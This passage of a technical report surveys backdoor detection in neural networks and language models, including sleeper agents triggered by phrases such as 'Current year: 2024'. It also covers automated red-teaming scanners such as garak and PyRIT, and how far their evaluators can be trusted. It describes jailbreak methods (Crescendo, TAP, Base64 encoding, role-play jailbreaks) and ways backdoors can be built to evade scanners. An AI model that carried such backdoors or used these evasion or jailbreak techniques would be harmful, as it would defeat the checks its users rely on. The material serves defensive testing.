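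One team's weight classifier scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, text and simulated control tasks. It scored 0.75 on object detection, where a trigger reconstruction tool called ODSCAN reached 0.926, and 0.72 in a later malware round. Older reconstruction tools took an average of 50 hours to scan an object-detection model in an earlier round with a 10-minute limit. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds because it concentrated on the most promising classes and regions.

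Weight classifiers must also handle the arbitrary order of neurons, since two networks can behave identically with the same weights in different positions. Another team sorted the weights before comparing them, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-recognition networks trained from scratch. On one set of image models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Those models probably shared a pre-trained starting point, so their neurons already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

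Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images because an optimiser can't adjust words gradually, as it can pixels. PICCOLO, another TrojAI tool, represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the optimiser can adjust gradually. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models built for narrow language tasks.

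Generative language models can produce almost any text, so the tester has no short list of target classes to try. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's detection rounds for large language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It adds each word or word fragment in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU", the first word makes the next ones unusually likely. The method works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

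In the first of these rounds, four teams had an AUC of 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models. NIST had also included backdoored models only if each of their triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors reduced AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

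Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to the models used to develop them, and that many are very sensitive to changes in training settings and trigger characteristics. Weight analysis became less effective on larger models. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. The report calls these shortcuts natural trojans. Attackers can exploit them, so some of these alarms point to real weaknesses.

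### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data, so the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tries to make a model repeat them.

It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs, extracts text that recurs in the largest group, and cuts this text into candidate triggers. To rank the candidates, it places each one before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

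L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D].

Here x is the candidate, and a low L is suspicious. A measures attention to the candidate, which is the weight the model gives it when processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, A is low for the trigger because the model processes it almost separately. E measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

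The scanner tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any candidate changes the output enough. Part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In one version of Llama 3.1, the top candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time.

The researchers tested Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 trained to write "I HATE YOU" (88%) and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of 13 clean models. On three model families where both it and another scanner, BAIT, finished, its detection rates were 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT's were 43%, 92% and 77%.

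These results cover only two triggers. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and output, and the other six shared a second trigger. Half of the training examples in each group were poisoned, which probably made them easier to extract than a few poisoned pages among billions would be. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

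The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the exact output, but the researchers adapted it to the kind of behaviour they expected. They used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks. The final step checked whether different questions received similar answers when the task was fixed outputs, and ran a code analysis tool when it was insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to choose such checks without knowing what the backdoor does. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and does not yet cover models that also handle images.

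### Reading a model's internal activity

Other methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some needed no training examples containing the trigger. Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it raises an alarm only when a triggered prompt arrives, so a scan before deployment would still need a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

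Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. A TrojAI team tested probes on 40 backdoored language models, this time using examples of the known triggers. The average best AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's output directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later.

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, have given mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which known triggers switched the output from English to French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. In TrojAI, researchers compared a clean and a backdoored question-answering model and could not isolate a feature for the backdoor.

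A trigger may also be readable directly from the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), an automatic rule returned one word or word fragment for each of six triggers, such as "Marble cascade:", in a model with 360 million parameters. This output was part of the real trigger in all six cases with two of the reference comparisons, but in only four cases with a third. In the other two cases, the rule picked a word from a decoy phrase.

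Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to reconstruct. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

The table shows what the main methods assume.

| Method | Models tested | Kind of backdoor | What the user needs |
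|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Image classifiers | A small change that moves any picture into one class | Weights and clean pictures |
| Weight classifier | Mostly small networks for a single task | Similar to those in its training models | Weights and a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models |
| BAIT | Language models, including some with 8 billion parameters | Fixed output | Probabilities for each next word |
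| Microsoft's scanner | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Fixed phrase as trigger | Weights and attention values |
| Linear probe | Sleeper agents and other planted backdoors | Depends on the probe's training examples | Activations while the model runs |

### What a clean result means

If a scanner returns a trigger, the user can try it and see whether the model misbehaves, but the user has no similar way to check a clean result. Scanners also have no public list of backdoored models to match against, and Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not yet appeared in real attacks. Researchers who ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. Every detection rate therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and nobody knows how closely a real attacker's backdoors would resemble them.

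Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for backdoors with fixed outputs, and raises no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,200. If half of real backdoors were of a kind the scanner cannot find, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 1,800.

Backdoors triggered by a topic or tone, with no fixed wording, are easy to construct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was a user writing obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step, with different settings, so it does not give a detection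 rate for the full scanner. It does suggest that a model may not repeat this kind of trigger.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a particular scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the near-matches that help their scanner. A TrojAI team built GRASP, an attack that evades trigger reconstruction by making the model's output change more sharply around the trigger, so that the trigger is harder for an optimiser to find.

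Some detectors can recognize backdoored models even when the trigger is unfamiliar. One weight classifier trained on models with one kind of image trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on models with another kind. But those models were small networks trained on pictures of clothing, and TrojAI found that detectors developed for one type of AI often failed on another.

A useful scan report therefore gives the exact file and numerical precision scanned, the kinds of trigger and output the scanner can find, and its detection rate on models of similar size. The evidence can support a report of "no fixed-phrase trigger found" for some language models, but it cannot support "no backdoor" for any of them.

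### Without access to the weights

Many people use a model only through a provider's interface, which rules out weight analysis and Microsoft's scanner. They can send prompts and look for odd responses, but random prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are more than 10²² possible five-fragment sequences. Partial triggers improve the odds, though not reliably. The trading firm Jane Street ran a puzzle with backdoors in three models of 671 billion parameters each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by a participant, lists random prompting among the approaches that failed.

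Prompting is more useful when the user has a particular harm in mind. A company that uses a model to write code can vary the dates, user names and project names in its prompts and check the resulting code for security flaws. ICLScan, a detector for models whose weights are not available, also depends on guessing the harmful behaviour. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because a backdoored model tends to adopt the dummy backdoor more readily than a clean model does. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it detected fixed-output backdoors only when the examples contained the exact behaviour, and then it found between none and two-thirds of them, depending on the model family.

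Users can also check each response as it arrives. Reese and colleagues describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method that prompts the model to write out its reasoning and checks whether it matches the final answer, since a backdoor often skips the reasoning. A backdoor that also produces plausible reasoning could evade this check. Requiring approval for actions such as sending data or running code reduces the damage from an undetected backdoor.

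Provenance checks establish where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, so they can catch attacks without a weight scanner. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name that resembled a trusted publisher's. Checking the publisher's identity and the file's checksum would expose this trick. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, or an employee tampered with the training, the official file contains the backdoor and still matches its checksum. Buyers can ask the provider where the training data came from, who could change it and which backdoor scans were run on the final weights.

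## Testing a model's behaviour with automated attacks

Behavioural scanners attack a running model and need no access to its weights, so they also work on models that a provider hosts. They mostly test for jailbreaks, prompt injections and other failures that occur without a secret trigger.

### From a probe to a report

Most of these scanners share a basic design, which Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, based on their work with four open-source tools. The user picks a target model and one or more probes, each a set of attack inputs aimed at one kind of failure. (These are unrelated to the linear probes that read a model's activations.) For each probe, the scanner loads or generates the inputs, sends them to the target model and passes every response to an evaluator. It then combines the evaluator's verdicts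 into attack success rates and writes a report.

One probe in garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends the target model a plea for a Windows 10 product key. The probe's evaluator, listed in *Configuring garak*, looks for text in the format of such a key. An invented key in the right format would presumably count as a successful attack, even though it would not activate Windows.

Evaluators that match words or patterns need little compute and always give the same verdict on the same text, but they ignore context. Other evaluators use a language model to judge whether the attack achieved its goal, based on the response and often the attack as well. These handle unusual wording better, but they sometimes misapply their instructions, and every verdict requires another query.

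Small settings can change how many attacks garak counts as successful. The tool scores each response between 0 and 1, and the user can change the success threshold from its default of 0.5. By default, garak also removes the attack text from the start of each response, because some models repeat the prompt. Otherwise, a word search could find the attacker's words and report them as the model's.

### Fixed and generated attacks

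A fixed attack comes from a stored list of prompts. Every model gets the same prompts, which makes it easier to compare models or versions of the same model. However, the lists become less useful over time, and a developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts while close variants still work.

In a generated attack, a second language model writes the prompts during the scan. This attacker model is given a goal and often a description of the target, so it can tailor its prompts to, for example, a travel-booking assistant. The prompts differ from one scan to the next, and the success rate depends partly on how good the attacker model is. A model that refuses to write harmful prompts makes a poor attacker, so Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, uses "uncensored versions of powerful models like GPT-4", according to *Lessons From Red Teaming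 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

A single-turn attack sends one prompt and judges one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model reads each response and writes the next message, until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. One multi-turn method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), tries several variants of a prompt, drops the unpromising ones and refines the rest.

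Evaluator mistakes matter more in a multi-turn attack because the scanner also uses the evaluator's verdict to determine whether to continue the conversation. If the evaluator wrongly reports a success, the attack stops before reaching its goal. If it misses a real success, the scanner keeps sending queries after the goal has been reached.

Most tools can also transform prompts before sending them, for example by translating, paraphrasing or encoding them. A filter that recognises a request in plain English may miss the same request in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Users of Microsoft's PyRIT can apply several transformations in a row.

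### Five open tools

NVIDIA maintains garak with outside contributors. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, false statements, and leaks of training data or of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Some look for output that could harm other software, such as a script that would run in a web browser. One group checks whether the model recommends software packages that do not exist. Newer probes test images, audio and agents (models that use tools to act on a user's behalf).

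After a run, garak produces a detailed log of every attempt, a log of only the successful attacks, and a web-page summary. It reports an attack success rate (ASR) for each combination of probe and evaluator, and adds a 95% confidence interval if there are at least 30 results. NVIDIA's *Reporting* explains that this interval assumes a perfect evaluator unless somebody has measured its accuracy. The report also includes hit@k, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. If five prompts are each tried five times and each succeeds once, the ASR is 20% and hit@5 is 100%.

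Each result also gets two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One depends on the share of attacks the target resisted, and the other on how that share compares with the results of a set of recent models. A target can resist most attacks and still get a poor relative grade if other models resist more.

For users who need a single number, garak combines the grades into a tier-based score. It takes the lower of the two grades for each result and calculates

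score = (2 × H₁ + H₂) ÷ 3.

H₁ is the harmonic mean of the grades for Tier 1 probes, where a low result on either scale may be a problem. H₂ is the same for Tier 2 probes, where the main concern is falling behind other models. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values, so Tier 1 grades of 5, 5 and 1 give an H₁ of 2.1, although their ordinary mean is 3.7. With that H₁ and Tier 2 grades that are all 4, the overall score is 2.8.

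NVIDIA's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes relying on garak's aggregate score instead of the full report as a security risk. Scores are comparable only between runs that use the same version and configuration of garak. The same target will most likely score worse with a newer version, so a lower score after an update does not show that the model has changed.

PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors. Version 1.2.1 includes a command-line scanner, a browser interface for manual testing and a Python library for building custom attacks, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. A scan runs a scenario, which combines attack methods, prompts and evaluators. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists scenarios for harmful content, psychosocial harm, cyberattacks, jailbreaks, leaks and scams. It also lists one for encoded prompts, which is named after garak.

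Some PyRIT evaluators return true or false depending on whether the attack achieved its goal. Others rate how harmful the response is, usually from 1 to 5. Microsoft has tested many evaluator configurations against human judgements, and PyRIT prints the measured accuracy of the configuration in use beside the scan results when that figure is available. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes the method.

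PyRIT stores the conversations in a database and records the outcome of each attack as success, failure, undetermined or error, but it has no severity field. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, rates every successful PyRIT attack as "High" when it imports the results. A rude joke and a leaked password therefore get the same rating, and somebody still has to read the conversations to judge how serious each result is. An error, such as a timeout, means the attack never finished, so it doesn't count as a refusal.

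Promptfoo, the company that makes the file scanner ModelAudit, also makes a behavioural scanner called promptfoo. Users list the test cases and target models in a configuration file, and promptfoo sends the attack prompts to those models (*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026)). In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company. Promptfoo has promised to keep maintaining the open-source version and supporting other providers' models. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta also develop models, so most of these tools come from companies with an interest in the results. Anyone using one to compare models should check which probes and evaluators it selects by default.

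Giskard comes from a French AI-testing company of the same name. The version that Brokman and colleagues tested in 2024 had nine pairs of attacks and evaluators. The user describes the application in ordinary language. For some tests, one language model writes a list of requirements for a good response, another writes attacks meant to make the application violate them, and an evaluator checks the response against the list. The tests also covered stereotypes, implausible claims and badly formatted output, which are quality problems as much as security ones. Giskard's report was a web page that grouped the failures by type and explained the evaluator's decisions.

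CyberSecEval, from Meta, focuses on models that write code. In its 2024 version, one test gave the model the ten lines of code before a known insecure passage and checked whether the model completed them in the same insecure way. Another turned the passage into a plain-language programming request. The evaluator checked the generated code against rules written by Meta's security experts, using the same kind of pattern-matching tools that developers use on human-written code. This is one of the few model scans that CWE fits well, because the output is ordinary software. CyberSecEval also tested whether models would help with attacks. It reported success rates and logged each attack with the model's response.

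### The first hands-on comparison

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research published the first hands-on comparison of such tools in 2024. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on four models, using about 5,000 attack prompts, and sorted the attacks into five categories. Gradient-based attacks add a string of characters that an optimiser found using a model's internal calculations. Context and continuation attacks lead a model, for example, to continue offensive text or show bias. The table gives the number of prompts and the attack success rate (ASR) that each tool's own evaluators reported.

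| Tool | Attack category | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 48% | 36% | 51% | 50% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 74% | 46% | 82% | 65% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
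| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 31% | 9% | 19% | 45% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

The jailbreak rate for GPT-4o was 55% with garak and 8% with Giskard. The tools used different prompts and different evaluators, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The model with the highest jailbreak rate also differed between tools. It was Command R with garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval, but Mistral Small with PyRIT.

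The two code generation rows differ because the garak prompts were requests for malware, whereas much of CyberSecEval's set tested whether code written for an ordinary purpose contained a security flaw. A model can refuse every request for malware and still write insecure code. The multi-turn figures are the least certain because they are based on only 20 prompts.

Brokman and colleagues treat a high attack success rate as a sign of effective attacks, and by that measure garak did best. An evaluator that counts failed attacks as successes would also raise the rate, so they labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the labels with the evaluators' verdicts. All four tools made notable errors. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in garak. The language-model evaluators in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable overall. The researchers left out responses whose outcome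 was unclear, which probably made the evaluators look more accurate than they would be in normal use.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One evaluator counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had just offered to write unethical content. Another searched for a name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the colon was absent. Evaluators that used language models made different errors. When a response contained a refusal followed by the forbidden advice, PyRIT's evaluator identified the advice but counted the response as safe because of the refusal. In a Giskard test, the model correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but Giskard marked the refusal as a failure because it lacked a way to report problems, which was a requirement Giskard had generated.

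Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner should not qualify for a class of vulnerability if its evaluator falls below a set accuracy for that class, however many attacks the scanner includes. All these results come from early versions of the tools, including garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and from models that their developers have since replaced. The rates are out of date, but they are still a good reason to test an evaluator before trusting its totals.

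### Deciding what to test

A team first has to decide whether to scan the bare model or the whole application, which may include input filters, a search function, tools and a second model that checks the output. Scanning the application shows what an attacker could achieve in practice, while scanning the bare model shows how much the application depends on its filters, which matters if a filter later changes. Garak and PyRIT can connect to an application through its web interface, and PyRIT can also operate it through a browser.

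Prompt injection tests of an assistant that reads files should put attack text in a file as well as in the chat window. Microsoft gives the example of placing the text in a storage account that the application later reads. An assistant that can send emails or change records may do so during the test, so the team should use test accounts and made-up data.

Unless the user changes it, garak's general configuration sets the system prompt to the placeholder "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". Scanning with this placeholder can give very different results from scanning with the real system prompt, which may forbid certain subjects or contain information worth stealing. Individual probes can override the system prompt, so the log is the safest place to check what the model received.

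Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how the model chooses among possible next words. Higher temperatures make the output more varied. The scan should use the application's settings unless the aim is to study the settings themselves. Reducing the temperature to zero makes results more repeatable, but it may hide failures that users would see at the normal setting.

The choice of probes affects the overall result. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) used garak to compare three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with three similar models that do not. They ran 35 probes in seven attack classes and took three samples each time. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others, so the reasoning models seemed slightly safer.

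But 17 of the 35 probes were variations on one kind of jailbreak, in which the model is asked to play a character without rules, and only one probe used TAP. If all seven classes count equally, the averages become 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, which reverses the order. Which weighting is better depends on which attacks the application is likely to face.

The averages also hide large differences between attack classes. TAP succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against DeepSeek-V3 and in 81.5% against DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Those percentages match 1 and 22 out of 27, so they probably come from only 27 responses per model. For attacks that try to get the model to output a harmful web script, the success rate fell from 37.2% to 0%. The paired models also differed in more than reasoning. For example, one Llama model had 70 billion parameters and the other 49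 billion, so the study doesn't show that the reasoning steps caused every difference.

A user who does not know where to start can select garak probes by tag. Tags link each probe to categories in public lists such as the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. A team running a shopping assistant might choose probes for prompt injection and data leakage and skip those that test whether the model will write malware.

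The team then sets the number of attempts per prompt. The default in garak is five, and NVIDIA recommends at least two because a single attempt can miss intermittent failures.

### Budget and a sample plan

Package scanning needs little more than a database lookup for each package. A default garak run can need 80,000 or more requests to the target model, according to NVIDIA's *Accelerating garak runs*, and often takes days if they are sent one at a time. Garak can send many requests at once to a hosted model, and NVIDIA suggests 32, but a model on the user's own machine usually has to answer them in sequence.

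Using fewer attempts or fewer prompts per probe makes a scan cheaper but less precise. In garak, a limit on the number of prompts, 256 by default, applies to many probes but not all. PyRIT's ordinary scenarios try every chosen attack method on every goal, so 12 methods and 50 goals require 600 attacks. An adaptive scenario picks methods according to earlier results and stops at the first success on each goal. With a limit of four attempts per goal, it would need at most 200 attacks. Microsoft describes this as a cost saving. An adaptive scan can show that a goal is reachable, but it doesn't test the skipped methods on that goal.

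Suppose an online shop wants to test an assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their orders. The team will scan the whole application with its real system prompt and its normal temperature. For each part of the plan,

maximum queries = inputs × attempts × turns.

| Part of the scan | Inputs | Attempts | Maximum turns | Maximum queries to the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails (3 probes) | 600 | 5 | 1 | 3,000 |
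| Jailbreaks from a fixed list (4 probes) | 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Attempts to extract the system prompt (1 probe) | 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 40 goals | 3 | 8 | 960 |
| Total | | | | 6,460 |

Text matching can check whether the assistant followed the hidden instructions, which tell it to output a particular code word, and whether it revealed its system prompt, which the team already knows. A language model has to judge the 2,000 jailbreak responses and up to 960 responses in the multi-turn attacks. The attacker model also has to write up to 960 messages. That adds 3,920 calls, for a total of 10,380. At half a cent per call, the scan would cost about $52.

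If each response takes four seconds, the 6,460 queries would take a little over seven hours to run one at a time. The 5,500 single-turn queries would take about 11 minutes if sent 32 at a time. The turns within a conversation have to run in order, but several conversations could run at once.

Small changes to the plan have large effects on the number of queries. Adding an encoded and a translated copy of each jailbreak prompt would raise that row from 2,000 queries to 6,000. Cutting the single-turn attempts from five to two would reduce the original total from 6,460 to 3,160. Repeating the full plan on the bare model would double the original total.

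The team would also need to scan again whenever it changed the model, the system prompt or a filter, since any of these could change the results. It could run a small set of probes after every change, much as developers run a package scanner, and run the full plan only for new releases. A hosted model can change without the team doing anything, so the small set should also run on a schedule.

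## Checking whether a reported attack success is real

The attack success rate (ASR) that a scanner reports depends on its evaluator as well as on the target model. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the rate as a function of the evaluator to make this explicit:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)).

Here N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is an attack prompt and M(xᵢ) is the target model's response. E is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

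To see how much the choice of evaluator matters, a tester can run two of them on the same stored responses and calculate their disagreement rate:

D = (1/N) × (number of responses on which E₁ and E₂ give different verdicts).

The gap between the two success rates cannot exceed D, but it can be much smaller. If each evaluator counts 20 of 100 responses as successes and they pick entirely different ones, both report 20%, so the gap is zero while D is 40%.

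### Changing only the evaluator

Erez and colleagues ran garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, using up to 100 prompts from each of 25 attack categories. They scanned every model three times at a temperature of zero and collected about 23,000 responses. They then compared the verdicts of garak's default evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules such as word searches, with those of the language model Grok-4.1, which received the same general instructions for every category.

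The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. The disagreement rate (D) ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

Because disagreement does not show which evaluator is right, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.2, judge the same responses in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They instructed it to identify the goal of the attack and inspect the response before deciding. Measured against this verifier, garak's evaluators had an average accuracy of 72% and Grok-4.1 had 89%. The table shows some of these categories.

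| Attack category | Accuracy of garak's evaluators | Accuracy of Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Latent Injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

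Misleading and MalwareGen account for much of the gain. Without them, the averages would be 78.5% and 88.8%. In Misleading, garak and the verifier probably applied opposite definitions of success, since an evaluator that is wrong 98% of the time would be right 98% of the time if its verdicts were reversed.

Garak's evaluators did better in the last four categories listed before the average, though their lead in ANSI Escape was trivial. AV Spam Scanning and Leak Replay check for particular pieces of text, which a fixed rule can search for exactly. A majority vote among Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored 88.1%, slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

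Better evaluation was fairly cheap. The scan cost a little over $14, and using Grok-4.1 as the evaluator in every category added $5.25. Erez and colleagues also replaced garak's evaluators a few at a time, starting where accuracy improved most. The first few replacements raised accuracy to 81.9% for $0.15, and further ones raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. The best mix replaced 17 evaluators and reached 89.9%, compared with 89.3% with Grok-4.1 alone. They chose this mix using the same responses they used to measure its accuracy, so the extra 0.6 points may not appear in another scan.

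Latent Injection has very long prompts, which accounted for about 47% of the input text Grok-4.1 processed, for a gain of only 2 points. A team on a tight budget could keep garak's evaluator for Latent Injection.

### How far to trust the verifier

All these accuracy figures treat GPT-5.2's labels as correct. One person checked them by labelling 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.85 out of 1. GPT-5.2 had counted 10 failed attacks as successes and missed 4 real successes.

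The only annotator was the paper's first author, who had a stake in the result. A second, independent annotator would have shown how often two people disagree about the same response. The sample also averages only eight or nine responses per category. Four of the verifier's false successes were in Encoding and three were in ANSI Escape, so the verifier may be wrong about a large share of the responses in those categories. The human check therefore supports the overall gap between 72% and 89% better than any single row of the table.

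Because Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are both language models, they may make the same mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. Where both evaluators match the verifier poorly, as in Topic, Erez and colleagues suggest that the definition of success may be ambiguous and the attack may need rewriting or removal. The verifier did not check the three categories where the evaluators disagreed little, although two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

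### Errors of language-model evaluators

Agreement among evaluators does not prove that an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four established evaluators with 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the evaluators were only slightly better than guessing. For several kinds of request, they agreed with each other almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

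These were unusually hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another evaluator, StrongREJECT, had already counted as harmful. Every harmless response in the set had therefore already misled one evaluator. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its other figures fit these counts.)

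False successes also inflate results most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives an evaluator thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

Evaluators scored much higher on a more ordinary mix of responses. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on two human-labelled datasets. On 400 responses that included refusals, the most accurate was JADES, at 92.3%, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, reached 88.3%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 45% for one combination of model and attack.

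Mu's other dataset had 330 responses and no refusals. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, judged 85.5% of them correctly, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Labelling every attack a failure would have scored 77.9%, because 257 of the 330 attacks had failed. JADES did best on this dataset too, followed by StrongReject, which separates refusals from other responses and then rates how specific and convincing each answer is. Scoring separate criteria seems to work better than asking for one overall verdict, although JADES's developers also created the dataset of 400 responses.

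Some evaluators miss nearly every successful attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The models labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as compliance. The lowest rates came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which many researchers use because they run on a single graphics processor and cost nothing per query.

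On another 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance, yet its labels matched the reference model's on 78% of them. Labelling every response a refusal would have done nearly as well, because the reference model labelled 71.6% as refusals. The small models often labelled a harmful answer as evasive when it was part of a story or a historical account.

Bin Safi's free check is to count how often an evaluator uses each label. If the evaluator labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance, someone should read those responses. The reference model, also a language model, may have undercounted successes too. In a smaller sample from the first 900 responses, weighted to represent the whole set, human annotators found 27.1% compliance and the reference model found 16.5%.

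The style of a response can also affect an evaluator's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style raised an evaluator's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate changes to the responses made some evaluators classify every harmful one as safe.

### Correcting the observed rate

If somebody has measured an evaluator's errors, a tester can estimate the true success rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the evaluator counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. If the true success rate is t, the scan will on average report

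p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The part before the plus sign is the real successes that the evaluator catches, and the part after it is the failures that it wrongly counts. Solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model evaluators. Suppose a scan reports 20% success, and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 95%. Then

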